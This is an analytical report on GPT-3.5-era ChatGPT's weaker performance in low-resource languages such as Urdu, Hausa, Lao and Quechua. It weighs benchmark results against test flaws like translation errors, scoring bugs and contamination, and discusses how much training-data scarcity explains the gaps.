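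News coverage made the results sound worse. Scientific American reported that 10% of replies were "unacceptable" in English, 20% in Spanish and 23% in Chinese, and that about 45% of Hindi replies were contradictory, not comprehensive or inappropriate. Those percentages match the total of the last three rows of the table, so they count every answer that GPT-3.5 did not rate above the reference, including correct but less complete ones. The less complete answers made up about three-fifths of the Hindi total.

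The study also has a weakness in that GPT-3.5 graded its own answers, and its grades for the Hindi ones are doubtful. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues asked the model to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On the largest collection of questions, its macro-averaged F1 was 0.85 in English and only 0.65 in Hindi.

Jin and colleagues had people with medical expertise check 103 of the labels in each language. The reviewers agreed with about 94% of the labels in English, 95% in Spanish, 78% in Chinese and 84% in Hindi. They saw GPT-3.5's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree, and the team could recruit only one reviewer for Hindi. Still, the share of answers with the top label was 35 percentage points lower in Hindi than in English. If the Hindi reviewer was right that about 16% of the labels needed changing, grading errors can't explain the whole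 gap. But such errors could greatly change the count of contradictions, because there were so few.

GPT-3.5's Hindi answers also varied more than its English ones. Jin and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how similar the answers were. On one set of questions, the Hindi answers had about half as much overlap in two-word phrases as the English ones, but scored only 3% lower on a measure of similarity in meaning. Someone who repeated a question in Hindi would probably have got quite different wording but similar advice.

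A poor Hindi answer could come from misreading the question or from failing to write a good reply, and the experiment can't separate the two. The Spanish results are better evidence. On the largest collection, GPT-3.5 distinguished correct from incorrect answers equally well in Spanish and English, with an F1 of 0.85 in both. But when it wrote the answers itself, 21% of the Spanish ones missed the top label, compared with 11% of the English ones. That suggests its writing lagged behind its reading in Spanish too, though it was slightly worse at recognizing correct answers in Spanish than in English on another measure and on a smaller collection.

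## Which languages were served worst?

GPT-3.5-era models did worst in most African languages, Indigenous languages of South America, and some languages with rarely used scripts, such as Lao. They did much better in Urdu. Urdu had the lowest score on XNLI, but that test covers only 15 languages, and most of the others have far more text online. Wider surveys include about 30 languages in which ChatGPT could hardly write.

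### Translation into 203 languages

*ChatGPT MT* (Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues, 2023), the widest survey, tested how well gpt-3.5-turbo translated 1,012 English sentences from FLORES-200 into 203 languages and language varieties, once with no examples in the prompt and once with five. It compared the results with those of NLLB, the system from Meta's No Language Left Behind project. It tested only translation out of English, because the English sentences came from Wikipedia and OpenAI had probably trained its models on them. The survey therefore measures the model's ability to write these languages, which was usually weaker than its ability to understand them.

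NLLB scored higher than ChatGPT in 169 of the 201 languages that had results for both systems (84.1%), and led by an average of 11.9 points on ChrF++. Given five examples, ChatGPT beat NLLB in 47% of the languages that Meta's project classed as high-resource, but in only 6% of the low-resource ones. The examples made little difference, adding 0.88 points on average.

ChatGPT lost some of these points by writing in the wrong language. Robinson and colleagues trained a program to identify the language of each translation. It detected the requested language in ChatGPT's output 72% of the time with no examples in the prompt and 83% with five, compared with 91% for NLLB. Some of the mismatches may be the program's own mistakes, since several of the languages are very similar.

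Like COMET scores, ChrF++ scores are hard to compare across languages. ChatGPT scored 31.0 in Chinese and 41.7 in Urdu, but that doesn't mean its Urdu was better. A Chinese character carries as much meaning as several letters, so choosing a different word from the human translator lowers the score more in Chinese. NLLB also scored much lower in Chinese (22.8) than in Urdu (48.9). ChatGPT's score was 36% higher than NLLB's in Chinese and 15% lower in Urdu.

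### What the worst results had in common

Robinson and colleagues also looked for language features that predicted how ChatGPT would do relative to NLLB. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and estimates how much each feature contributes. The number of Wikipedia pages in the language had the largest weight (51%), followed by the number of tokens ChatGPT needed for an average sentence (16%) and the share of basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation in the text (10%). Membership of the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba, Zulu, Swahili and Wolof, had a weight of 5%, and no script reached 1%.

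A single, simpler decision tree gave similar results. ChatGPT was furthest behind NLLB in Niger-Congo languages with fewer than 3,707 Wikipedia pages. It beat NLLB in only one group, languages with more than 58,344 pages, fairly few tokens per sentence and few basic Latin characters. That group included some of the large East Asian languages, in which NLLB was weak.

These weights are a rough guide because the features overlap. A language with many Wikipedia pages usually has plenty of other text online, and the method may attribute the effect of both to one feature. The effect of script is also hard to isolate. If only one or two languages in the survey use a script, the method is unlikely to detect its effect, and a high token count may already account for most of it.

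### The badly served groups

The table sorts some of the languages into groups and gives the ChrF++ scores without examples. Across all 203 languages, ChatGPT averaged 32.3.

| Group | Language | ChatGPT | NLLB | ChatGPT as a share of NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken, with little web text | Urdu | 41.7 | 48.9 | 85% |
| Widely spoken, with little web text | Bengali | 38.5 | 50.0 | 77% |
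| Widely spoken, with little web text | Telugu | 34.4 | 55.9 | 62% |
| African | Zulu | 25.2 | 53.3 | 47% |
| African | Yoruba | 11.4 | 25.5 | 45% |
| African | Hausa | 22.2 | 53.5 | 41% |
| African | Igbo | 14.7 | 41.4 | 36% |
| Regional languages of Indonesia | Sundanese | 39.0 | 44.7 | 87% |
| Regional languages of Indonesia | Buginese | 23.3 | 33.7 | 69% |
| Rarely used scripts | Burmese | 19.8 | 32.0 | 62% |
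| Rarely used scripts | Lao | 18.5 | 46.2 | 40% |
| Rarely used scripts | Santali | 0.2 | 26.3 | 1% |

Even gibberish can score in the low teens, as ChatGPT's Santali output shows. Santali is an Indian language with its own alphabet, Ol Chiki, which ChatGPT could not produce without examples. With five examples it imitated the letters and its score rose to 14.4, but Robinson and colleagues found no coherence or accuracy in the output. Without examples, ChatGPT scored below 10 in about 30 languages and varieties, roughly three-quarters of them African.

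**Widely spoken languages.** ChatGPT scored above its average in Urdu, Bengali and Telugu, and Telugu was the weakest of the three. Results in *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), the successor to *MEGA*, fit this order. On IndicQA, a question-answering test in 11 Indian languages, gpt-3.5-turbo had an F1 of 55.9 in Hindi, 49.5 in Bengali and 32.9 in Telugu. Its lowest score was 22.1, in Odia. On XStoryCloze, where guessing gives 50%, the model picked the right story ending 73.1% of the time in Telugu, 18 points below its Hindi score. Neither test included Urdu.

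**African languages.** ChatGPT did badly in most African languages, but it scored 60.1 in Swahili, slightly above NLLB, and 67.0 in Afrikaans, which is closely related to Dutch. Swahili and Zulu belong to the same branch of the Niger-Congo family, so ancestry can't explain why ChatGPT matched NLLB in Swahili but got less than half its score in Zulu. Swahili had about 167,000 Wikipedia pages, far more than the languages with the worst results.

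In *How Good are Commercial Large Language Models on African Languages?*, Ojo and Ogueji (2023) tested ChatGPT in January and February 2023, before the API opened. For each language, they had it sort a sample of 100 news headlines into five topics (six for Somali), with two solved examples per topic. They then repeated the test with a second sample.

| Language | ChatGPT (F1) | Best earlier system (F1) |
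|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 77.9 | 91.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| Zulu | 54.8 | 79.6 |
| Somali | 51.3 | 79.9 |
| Malagasy | 51.1 | 67.3 |

Random guessing would score around 20, so ChatGPT understood a good part of the headlines in all five languages. It did much better on the Hausa headlines than its Hausa translations would suggest, perhaps because a few familiar names or words can reveal a headline's topic.

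Ojo and Ogueji also reported translation scores below 1 on BLEU, a measure that usually runs from 0 to 100. They probably used a scale from 0 to 1, since one of the Pidgin translations they print matches the human version almost word for word, and Robinson and colleagues got 38.0 for Swahili on a variant of BLEU. The printed examples are more informative than the scores. ChatGPT translated a Yoruba phrase about water getting too hot as "Water is poured into the container", and in another sentence it swapped the words for "man" and "woman". Its Nigerian Pidgin was closer to the original, as you'd expect of a language that shares much of its vocabulary with English.

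Questions that required knowledge as well as language were harder still. The AfriQA benchmark has questions in ten African languages, which the model must answer without a passage to consult. With four examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged an F1 of 12.6 in the test by Ahuja and colleagues, ranging from 4.4 in Bemba and 4.9 in Wolof to 20.5 in Igbo. There is no English version for comparison, but GPT-4 averaged 27.9, so at least some of the questions that gpt-3.5-turbo got wrong were answerable.

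**Regional languages of Indonesia.** Buginese is a small language, but Sundanese has tens of millions of speakers. ChatGPT's ChrF++ score for Sundanese was 87% of NLLB's, yet the native speaker who assessed its output for Bang and colleagues judged none of its 30 translations into Sundanese to be correct. Both results can be true because ChrF++ gives partial credit for flawed sentences, and NLLB's own Sundanese may have contained many errors. Bang and colleagues also used an earlier version of ChatGPT. A high share of NLLB's score therefore shows that ChatGPT was competitive with a specialized system, not that a speaker would have accepted its translations.

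**Rarely used scripts.** ChatGPT did poorly in Burmese, Lao, Amharic and Sinhala, whose scripts few other languages use. The table's figure for Burmese may overstate ChatGPT's ability, because NLLB was also weak in that language. Google Translate scored 40.4 in Burmese, about twice ChatGPT's score.

A few languages appear in FLORES-200 in two scripts, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the script from that of the language. ChatGPT's scores in the two scripts differed by 14.3 points on average. Banjar, another Indonesian language, scored 35.9 in Latin script and 10.4 in Arabic script. Standard Arabic showed the reverse, scoring 53.8 in Arabic script and 22.8 in Latin. The Latin alphabet was therefore not an advantage in itself, and scores seem to have depended on whether people usually write the language in that script, since this determines how much of it a model can learn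 from.

**Indigenous languages of South America.** ChatGPT scored 4.7 in Aymara, 6.3 in Guarani and 9.3 in Quechua, between 16% and 35% of NLLB's scores, although all three languages use Latin letters. On XCOPA, gpt-3.5-turbo got 54.6% in Quechua, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Results in these languages were as bad as in many of the African ones. They have little effect on the statistical analysis only because FLORES-200 includes so few of them.

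### Speakers and scores

Languages with many speakers did not always get good results. The table combines speaker numbers from Lai and colleagues with translation scores from Robinson and colleagues.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | ChatGPT | NLLB | ChatGPT as a share of NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 602 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 85% |
| Bengali | 272 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 77% |
| Urdu | 231 | 41.7 | 48.9 | 85% |
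| Marathi | 99 | 34.3 | 48.0 | 71% |
| Swahili | 71 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 103% |
| Swedish | 13 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 104% |

Bengali has about 21 times as many speakers as Swedish, but ChatGPT scored far below NLLB in Bengali and above it in Swedish. Welsh has fewer than a million speakers, yet ChatGPT scored 64.7 in it, or 91% of NLLB's score. That is a better result than for any of the four South Asian languages in the table.

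Six languages are too few to establish a general rule, and Robinson and colleagues did not include speaker numbers in their analysis. Many of the lowest-ranked languages in their survey have few speakers, so speaker numbers probably have some predictive value across all 203. They are a poor guide among larger languages, where the amount of text online varies enormously. Swahili did better than Urdu here, as it had on XNLI, despite having less text online, so the amount of web text does not explain every case either.

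### Languages and spellings that the tests left out

FLORES-200 covers about 3% of the world's more than 7,000 languages. But most people speak a widely used language, and *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) estimates that benchmarks in 100 to 200 languages cover 80–95% of the world's speakers. ChatGPT probably did worse in the untested languages than in the tested ones, because languages with a written standard and professional translators are more likely both to be included in a benchmark and to have text online.

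Most dialects are missing too, though FLORES-200 includes several regional varieties of Arabic. ChatGPT scored 53.8 in Standard Arabic, 42.3 in Egyptian and 36.3 in Moroccan, and NLLB's scores fell by similar amounts. Scores for standard Urdu or Hausa may therefore not apply to untested dialects of those languages.

The surveys also use edited prose with standard spelling. None tested Urdu in Latin letters, which many people use in messages. The closest evidence is from Arabic, where ChatGPT scored 31 points lower in Latin letters than in Arabic script. Google Translate also scored 27 points lower, which suggests the weakness was not peculiar to ChatGPT. But the comparison may exaggerate the problem for Urdu. It tests writing, and a model might read Latin-letter Urdu better than it writes it. Informal Urdu also has no fixed spelling, so a measure based on matching letters would give readable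 answers lower scores.

### Whether the same languages are still last

The ranking of languages changed little with GPT-4, although scores rose. In tests by Ahuja and colleagues, both gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 scored lowest in Urdu on XNLI, Burmese on XStoryCloze and Quechua on XCOPA. On AfriQA, the lowest-scoring language changed from Bemba to Wolof.

Wolof also had the lowest scores in *AfroBench* (2023), whose 2025 version covers 64 African languages and newer models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On a subset of 14 languages, scores rose with the amount of text on the web, from Wolof, with about 5 megabytes, to Swahili, which had over 2.4 gigabytes and the highest scores of the African languages. The choice of model mattered more in the African languages than in English. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, was within a few points of the leading commercial models in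 English but more than 20 points behind GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the African languages.

*AfroBench* can't show whether African languages still trail Asian ones, since it has no Asian languages. Pomerenke and colleagues cover up to 200 languages worldwide, with tests of translation, mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025 English scored highest, and French, Spanish, Portuguese and German also scored high. Swahili, the best-served language in *AfroBench*, was well behind these European languages and scored poorly for a language with so many speakers.

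That survey is better at showing broad differences than at ranking individual languages. It uses only ten questions for each combination of model, task and language, so one answer moves a result by ten points, although averaging over models and tasks removes some of the noise. Many of the questions are machine translations, and these translations may be worst in the languages with the least text. The survey also averages strong and weak models, so a low score for a language does not mean the best model of 2025 handled it badly.

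## How much of the measured gap came from the tests?

When Lai and colleagues machine-translated the XNLI instructions into each test's language, ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 6.3% in Urdu, 5.6% in Hindi and 11.5% in Thai. Random guessing would have given 33.3%, so the Urdu score can't measure how well ChatGPT understood Urdu. Less obvious faults affected other results. Some exaggerated the gap with English and others hid part of it, but most of the gap on XNLI remains after a rough allowance for them.

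### Scores below chance

A score of 6.3% is too low to come from random guessing. The part of XNLI that Lai and colleagues used has 2,490 sentence pairs per language, so random guessing would nearly always score within two percentage points of 33.3%. If every answer the model gave was one of the three labels, it could score 6.3% only by systematically avoiding the right one.

Invalid outputs are the most likely cause. The English prompt told ChatGPT to answer with exactly "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". After Google Translate turned that into Urdu, ChatGPT may have replied with words or spellings that the scoring program did not recognize. In that case, the program recognized about 19% of the replies if ChatGPT was only guessing in them (6.3 / 33.3), or about 14% if ChatGPT was as accurate in them as it had been with English instructions (6.3 / 43.7).

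ChatGPT may also have used the Urdu labels differently from the answer key, because "entailment" is a technical term and may have been poorly translated. If so, ChatGPT could have understood the sentences and still got most of the answers wrong.

The raw replies would show whether invalid outputs or mismatched labels caused the low score. If most replies contained no recognizable label, and ChatGPT did at least as well as chance on the rest, the cause was invalid outputs. If most had a label but one label kept appearing where another belonged, the labels were mismatched. Lai and colleagues did not report these counts for XNLI. For summarization, they reported that ChatGPT returned some text 99% of the time in English, 82% in Hindi, 59% in Thai and 42% in Bengali. Blank replies at the Hindi rate of 18% would not be enough to produce a score of 5.6%, though the rate may have been different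 for XNLI's much shorter texts.

The reading test, XQuAD, gives better evidence that the format of the replies mattered. When the instructions were in Russian instead of English, ChatGPT's exact-match score fell from 30.2 to 22.4, but its F1 score, which gives partial credit, rose from 49.1 to 52.6. Vietnamese showed the same pattern. ChatGPT was probably finding the right part of the passage and adding words around it. In Hindi, both scores fell, exact match from 17.5 to 0.6 and F1 from 37.8 to 22.9, so some of the loss may have come from worse answers and not just extra words.

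Averaged over all 15 XNLI languages, ChatGPT scored 57.0% with English instructions and 37.3% with translated ones. Translated instructions would have widened Urdu's gap from 26.5 points to 63.9, and nearly all of the increase would have come from the test. But translated instructions sometimes helped. They raised the average on the commonsense questions from 47.8% to 51.9%, with gains of 11 points in both French and Swahili, although Urdu fell from 34.7% to 24.5%. They also raised accuracy on Urdu part-of-speech tagging by 2.3 points.

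Lai and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT understood tasks better when the instructions were in English, the main language of its training text. That may be true, but their experiment compared instructions that researchers wrote in English with unchecked machine translations, and one mistranslated instruction can spoil every answer in a language. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested newer models that grade other models' writing, in languages including Spanish and Basque, and also found that English instructions often worked better than translated ones.

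Some invalid outputs reflect a problem with the model rather than the test. When Ahuja and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo solved examples in English followed by a question in Quechua or Haitian Creole, it often replied that it did not understand the language. It almost never did so when the examples were in the same language as the question. Counting such a reply as wrong may understate what the model could do, but someone who typed the question into ChatGPT would have got no answer either.

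### Small samples

A score can also be off because the test was short. ChatGPT translated 7 of 30 Javanese sentences correctly into English in the test by Bang and colleagues, or 23%. For a share p of n answers, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 7/30 and n = 30, the interval is (0.297 ± 0.164) / 1.128, or roughly 12% to 41%.

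For Sundanese, with 9 correct, the interval is 17% to 48%, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT understood Javanese or Sundanese better. For Korean, with 22 correct, the interval is 56% to 86%, which doesn't overlap with either of the others, so even 30 sentences were enough to show that ChatGPT understood Korean better than both.

The larger tests are much more precise. ChatGPT was tested on 2,490 XNLI pairs per language, so the margin of error on its 26.5-point gap between English and Urdu is less than 3 points.

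Small samples are as likely to hide a gap as to inflate it. But if researchers test many languages and highlight the worst, that language's low score probably reflects bad luck as well as real difficulty, and it would tend to rise in a second test. The formula also accounts only for chance in which sentences were sampled, not for a strict judge or a bad answer key. A longer test would not fix either of those problems.

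### Errors in the translated questions

XNLI's labels are unreliable in some languages. Professional translators put the English sentence pairs into 14 other languages, and each pair kept its original label. They translated the two sentences in each pair separately, without seeing the label, so they could easily change how the sentences related to each other. In one Urdu pair, the translated premise described a beautiful day instead of "a pretty scary day". It no longer contradicted the hypothesis, which was about a relaxing day, but the pair was still labeled "contradiction".

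In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) had native speakers label 200 pairs in each of English, Hindi and Urdu. Their labels matched the official ones 90.5% of the time in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu.

The share of Urdu answers that were wrong may be lower than 40%. The annotators also agreed with each other less in Urdu than in English, mostly because they disagreed over whether a pair was neutral. The fine-tuned mT5-XXL scored 82.9% in Urdu, which also suggests a lower share.

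Agrawal and colleagues also measured how the translations affected a model's score. They fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples, then tested it on the original translations and new ones by Google Translate. Its Urdu score rose from 74.0% to 81.8%. It scored 89.3% in English, so the new translations cut its Urdu gap from 15.3 points to 7.5. The table shows what ChatGPT would have scored with English instructions if new translations had helped it as much as they helped XLM-R.

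| Language | ChatGPT's score | XLM-R's gain from new translations | ChatGPT's score with the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 64.8 | 1.8 | 66.6 |
| Swahili | 50.3 | 4.6 | 54.9 |
| Hindi | 48.8 | 4.9 | 53.7 |
| Thai | 44.7 | 3.7 | 48.4 |
| Urdu | 43.7 | 7.8 | 51.5 |

On this estimate, translation errors account for 7.8 of the 26.5 points between ChatGPT's English and Urdu scores, leaving a gap of 18.7. Thai would then have the lowest score instead of Urdu. The estimate is rough, since ChatGPT might have gained more or less than XLM-R did. Machine translations also tend to be more literal, which may make them easier for a model, but they contain errors too. Native speakers' labels matched the official ones for only 71% of the new Urdu pairs.

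Not every translated test has this problem. Agrawal and colleagues ran a similar check on the Hindi questions in MLQA, a reading test, and found no sign that the translators had changed the meaning.

### School mathematics and number formats

A correction to a mathematics test had a much larger effect on the strongest recent models. The test, MGSM, consists of 250 school mathematics problems, which professional translators put from English into ten other languages. Every answer is a whole number, so scoring should be simple. But *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and only 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. It scored 95.2% in Swahili, which has far less text online than French.

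The scoring program caused much of the French gap. It treated a full stop as a decimal point and dropped any zeros after it, so it read "2.000", the French format for two thousand, as 2. A better program raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points on the original questions. In Bengali, models sometimes answered in Bengali numerals, which the program failed to match with the answer key. Converting the numerals and correcting the questions raised the Bengali score of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, from 45.2% to 91.2%.

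Many of the questions were wrong too. In one problem, "every second glass" is cheaper in the English original, but each additional glass is cheaper in the German translation, which changes the answer. Another German translation asked how many girls were in the girl scouts, instead of how many were not. Peter and colleagues also edited 22 of the English originals, mostly to remove ambiguities.

With both the questions and the scoring corrected, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French. The gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, a difference of three questions. The result was different for weaker models.

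| Model | French gap, before and after | Telugu gap, before and after | Swahili gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 → 1.2 | 5.2 → 0.0 | 2.4 → 1.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4 → 1.6 | 17.6 → 7.6 | 7.6 → 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 → 4.0 | 11.2 → 6.8 | 13.2 → 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 13.2 → 2.0 | 9.2 → 1.6 | 22.0 → 18.4 |

Correcting the test removed most of the French gap for every model in the table, but two of the smaller models kept nearly all of their Swahili gap. Those two are a better guide to GPT-3.5 than GPT-5 is. GPT-5 could solve nearly all of the problems in any of the languages, so most of its gap came from the test. GPT-3.5-era models were far from that level in Urdu or Hindi.

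The method may also have removed some real gaps. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most of the strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated or reworded the translations until models could solve them. This finds bad translations, but it can also replace good ones that the models got wrong. The gains from better scoring don't have this weakness, since the models' answers stayed the same. The strongest models now score close to 100% on MGSM in every language, so it can no longer show differences between languages that a harder test might reveal.

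### Exam questions about the United States

Even a perfectly translated test can be a poor one for people who speak the language. MMLU, a widely used English test, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and law. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people review 2,850 of these questions. The reviewers judged by majority vote that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Of those that needed cultural knowledge, 86.5% were about Western culture and 4% about South Asian culture.

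This bias can widen or narrow the measured gap. References to American institutions are hard to translate, so they may lower a model's scores in other languages. But a translated exam leaves out most of what people in Pakistan or Nigeria would want to know about their own countries. If a model is less accurate on Pakistani law than on American law, a translated exam won't show it, and Urdu speakers may find the model less useful than they would expect from its score. The second effect is probably larger for everyday use.

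Cultural bias doesn't explain why scores were lower in low-resource languages. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on 42 languages. Accuracy was much lower in the low-resource languages even on questions that needed no cultural knowledge, many of them about science or medicine. The study included neither Urdu nor GPT-3.5, but there is no obvious reason why the older model would have been an exception.

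Singh and colleagues also found that machine translation can make a gap look smaller than it is. On questions that needed cultural knowledge, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better in Yoruba on machine translations than on human ones. In French, models generally did better on the human translations. They suggest that the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text and so handled more such text well. If so, people who write natural Yoruba would get worse answers than scores on a machine-translated test suggest.

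The quality of machine translation is also a problem. Before *Global MMLU*, the most widely used multilingual version of MMLU was a translation into 26 languages by ChatGPT itself, running on GPT-3.5. Professionals who reviewed Google's Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish translations for *Global MMLU* edited 38.5% of the questions, although some edits only improved the style.

### Test questions in the training data

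A model may do well on a test because it saw the questions and answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Ahuja and colleagues looked for indirect signs of it. They asked GPT-4 to fill in a description of each dataset, including its languages and format. They also checked whether people could read the test questions online without downloading a file, and whether the dataset came out before September 2021, when the models' main training text ended.

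XNLI and XQuAD failed all three checks. GPT-4 described both correctly, and both were easy to find online and old enough to have been in its training data. There was less reason to suspect XStoryCloze, the story-ending test, because GPT-4 could describe it only partly and it came out in 2023. These checks can't show that a model memorized any answers, because a model can learn what XNLI is from the many papers about it. And Ahuja and colleagues questioned GPT-4, not GPT-3.5.

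Ahuja and colleagues argue that the true gap may be larger than the measured one, because the models did badly in low-resource languages even though they may have seen the tests in training. That follows only if this contamination helped those languages at least as much as it helped English. Peter and colleagues point out that the training text may contain more of the English questions. Contamination would then raise the English score most and inflate the gap.

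One comparison suggests that having seen the translated questions did not help the model much. The version of XNLI in 11 Indian languages came out in April 2022, after the training text for GPT-3.5 ended. If gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized the older Urdu questions, its Urdu score should have been higher than its scores on the newer test, but it was within their range. The comparison does not cover the English questions, which had been online for years, so contamination could still have inflated the gap by raising the English score.

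### Changes to the model

OpenAI's updates to the model are another reason to be cautious about comparing scores. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Much of the increase came from when the model gave its answer. The March version tended to write "No" before working through the steps. Sometimes the steps led it to the correct conclusion that the number was prime, but the scoring program took the first answer. The June version usually worked through the steps before answering. But accuracy also rose from 50.5% to 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for steps, so format may not have been the only change.

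*ChatLog* (2023) repeated questions from 21 benchmarks over time and recorded smaller changes, most of which Chen and colleagues describe as below 5%. Neither project was designed to compare languages. An update that affected all languages equally would not change the gap, but one that made replies easier to score could help most in languages where many replies had been invalid.

Lai and colleagues suggest that different versions of ChatGPT may explain why some other researchers got better results when they wrote the instructions in the test's language. This is hard to check now that OpenAI has retired the models. Comparisons between languages within one study are safer, because the researchers usually tested all the languages at about the same time.

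### What remains of the gap

Even allowing for these problems, ChatGPT did much worse in Urdu than in English on XNLI. Its estimated gap of 18.7 points on better translations is two and a half times XLM-R's gap of 7.5. Invalid outputs are unlikely to explain the rest. When Ahuja and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt, which should have made the format clear, the gap was still 27.1 points, or 19.3 after subtracting the same 7.8 points for translation errors. Contamination of the English questions might explain some of that, but no one has measured how much.

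The tests are also unlikely to explain the very low translation scores for languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Lao. Robinson and colleagues used a large sample, and ChatGPT didn't have to choose from a list of labels. Errors in the human translations would have lowered NLLB's scores too, yet NLLB scored more than twice as high as ChatGPT in all three languages. Some of ChatGPT's translations were in the wrong language, but that is a real failure for anyone who wanted a translation.

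Small differences are much less reliable. The tests can't show that Urdu was harder for ChatGPT than Thai, or that Javanese was harder than Sundanese. A gap of a few points between two well-served languages may come entirely from number formats or translation errors.

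## How far does the shortage of training text explain the gap?

The shortage of training text probably explains a large part of the gap, but not all of it. On XNLI, GPT-3.5-era models generally did better in languages with more text, but ChatGPT scored 50.3% in Swahili and 43.7% in Urdu, even though Urdu has more than three times Swahili's share of Common Crawl. Experiments with smaller models suggest that text in related languages can partly replace missing text, which could be one reason for such exceptions. The quality of the text and the tuning on human feedback may also have mattered.

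### Why less text should mean lower scores

A model learns a word from the sentences in which it appears. GPT-3's training text had about 183 billion words of English and 35 million of Catalan. A word used once in every million words would appear about 183,000 times in the English text and 35 times in the Catalan. A word 50 times rarer would still appear about 3,700 times in the English text, but would have an even chance of never appearing in the Catalan.

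Grammar takes less text to learn than facts do, because the same patterns recur in sentence after sentence. *Goldfish* (2024), which trained small models on one language each, gives an example in English. After training on 5 megabytes of text, a model given the prompt "Goldfish are" kept repeating "of the most". After a gigabyte, it wrote that goldfish are a species found in the sea. The sentence is grammatical but false, because goldfish live in fresh water.

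A small collection may also cover few styles of writing. Chang, Arnett and colleagues gathered at least 100,000 tokens of text in 1,329 languages, largely thanks to Bible translations, for *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023). A model could learn a good deal of grammar from the Bible, but not how people discuss everyday matters such as a rash or a phone bill.

When a model has seen too little of something in Urdu, it has to rely on what it learned from other languages, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. If this account is right, models should score higher in languages with more text. They should also do better in a language than the amount of its own text would suggest if it has a close relative with plenty of text.

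### How closely scores followed the amount of text

Ahuja and colleagues compared gpt-3.5-turbo's scores in each language with the amount of training text in that language, using the counts for GPT-3 as a stand-in. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means scores rose in a perfect straight line with the amount of text and 0 means no such relationship. The last column gives the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real link.

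| Test | Correlation | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI and its Indian version) | 0.89 | Under 0.1% |
| Recognizing paraphrases (PAWS-X) | 0.85 | 3.1% |
| Reading (XQuAD) | 0.78 | 0.4% |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 0.70 | 3.5% |
| Reading in Indian languages (IndicQA) | 0.63 | 5.1% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Summaries (XL-Sum) | 0.45 | 1.1% |
| Finding names (PAN-X) | 0.41 | 0.6% |
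| Part-of-speech tagging (UDPOS) | 0.29 | 9.5% |
| Reading (TyDiQA) | −0.46 | 20.7% |
| Spotting toxic comments (Jigsaw) | −0.67 | 14.1% |

Based on the squared correlations, a straight line can account for about 80% of the variation between languages for inference but only 17% for finding names. Some of the weak results, such as those for TyDiQA and tagging, probably reflect problems with the tests.

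The zero-shot XNLI results from Lai and colleagues show a similar pattern. Across the benchmark's 15 languages, the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and ChatGPT's score in that language is 0.81.

These correlations can't show that more text caused the higher scores. Languages with little text also tend to have worse test translations, and the tokenizer usually splits their text into more pieces. Ahuja and colleagues found that finer splitting was also associated with lower scores on several tests. They tried to separate the effects of splitting and text quantity by comparing French and Japanese, which the tokenizer splits about equally finely. GPT-3's training text had about 3.5 billion tokens of French and 214 million of Japanese, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 72.1% in French and 67.2% in Japanese on PAWS-X. That fits the idea that the amount of text matters on its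 own, but French is also much closer to English.

### Swahili and Urdu

Swahili's lead over Urdu on XNLI, which seems to count strongly against the idea that scores depend on the amount of text, was much smaller or absent in most of the other models for which Ahuja and colleagues reported results. BLOOMZ, in the table, is a version of the open model BLOOM tuned on many tasks.

| Model | Swahili | Urdu | Swahili's lead |
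|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 49.7 | 57.2 | −7.5 |
| XLM-R Large | 71.2 | 71.7 | −0.5 |
| mT5-base | 69.4 | 68.3 | 1.1 |
| BLOOMZ | 50.4 | 50.0 | 0.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 56.3 | 49.1 | 7.2 |

Errors in the Urdu test probably account for about half of ChatGPT's 6.6-point zero-shot lead in Swahili over Urdu. If better translations had helped ChatGPT as much as they helped XLM-R, that lead would have shrunk to 3.4 points. On the machine translations that Agrawal and colleagues used, XLM-R scored 4.5 points higher in Urdu than in Swahili. This fits the expected pattern, since XLM-R had trained on 5.7 gigabytes of Urdu and 1.6 of Swahili.

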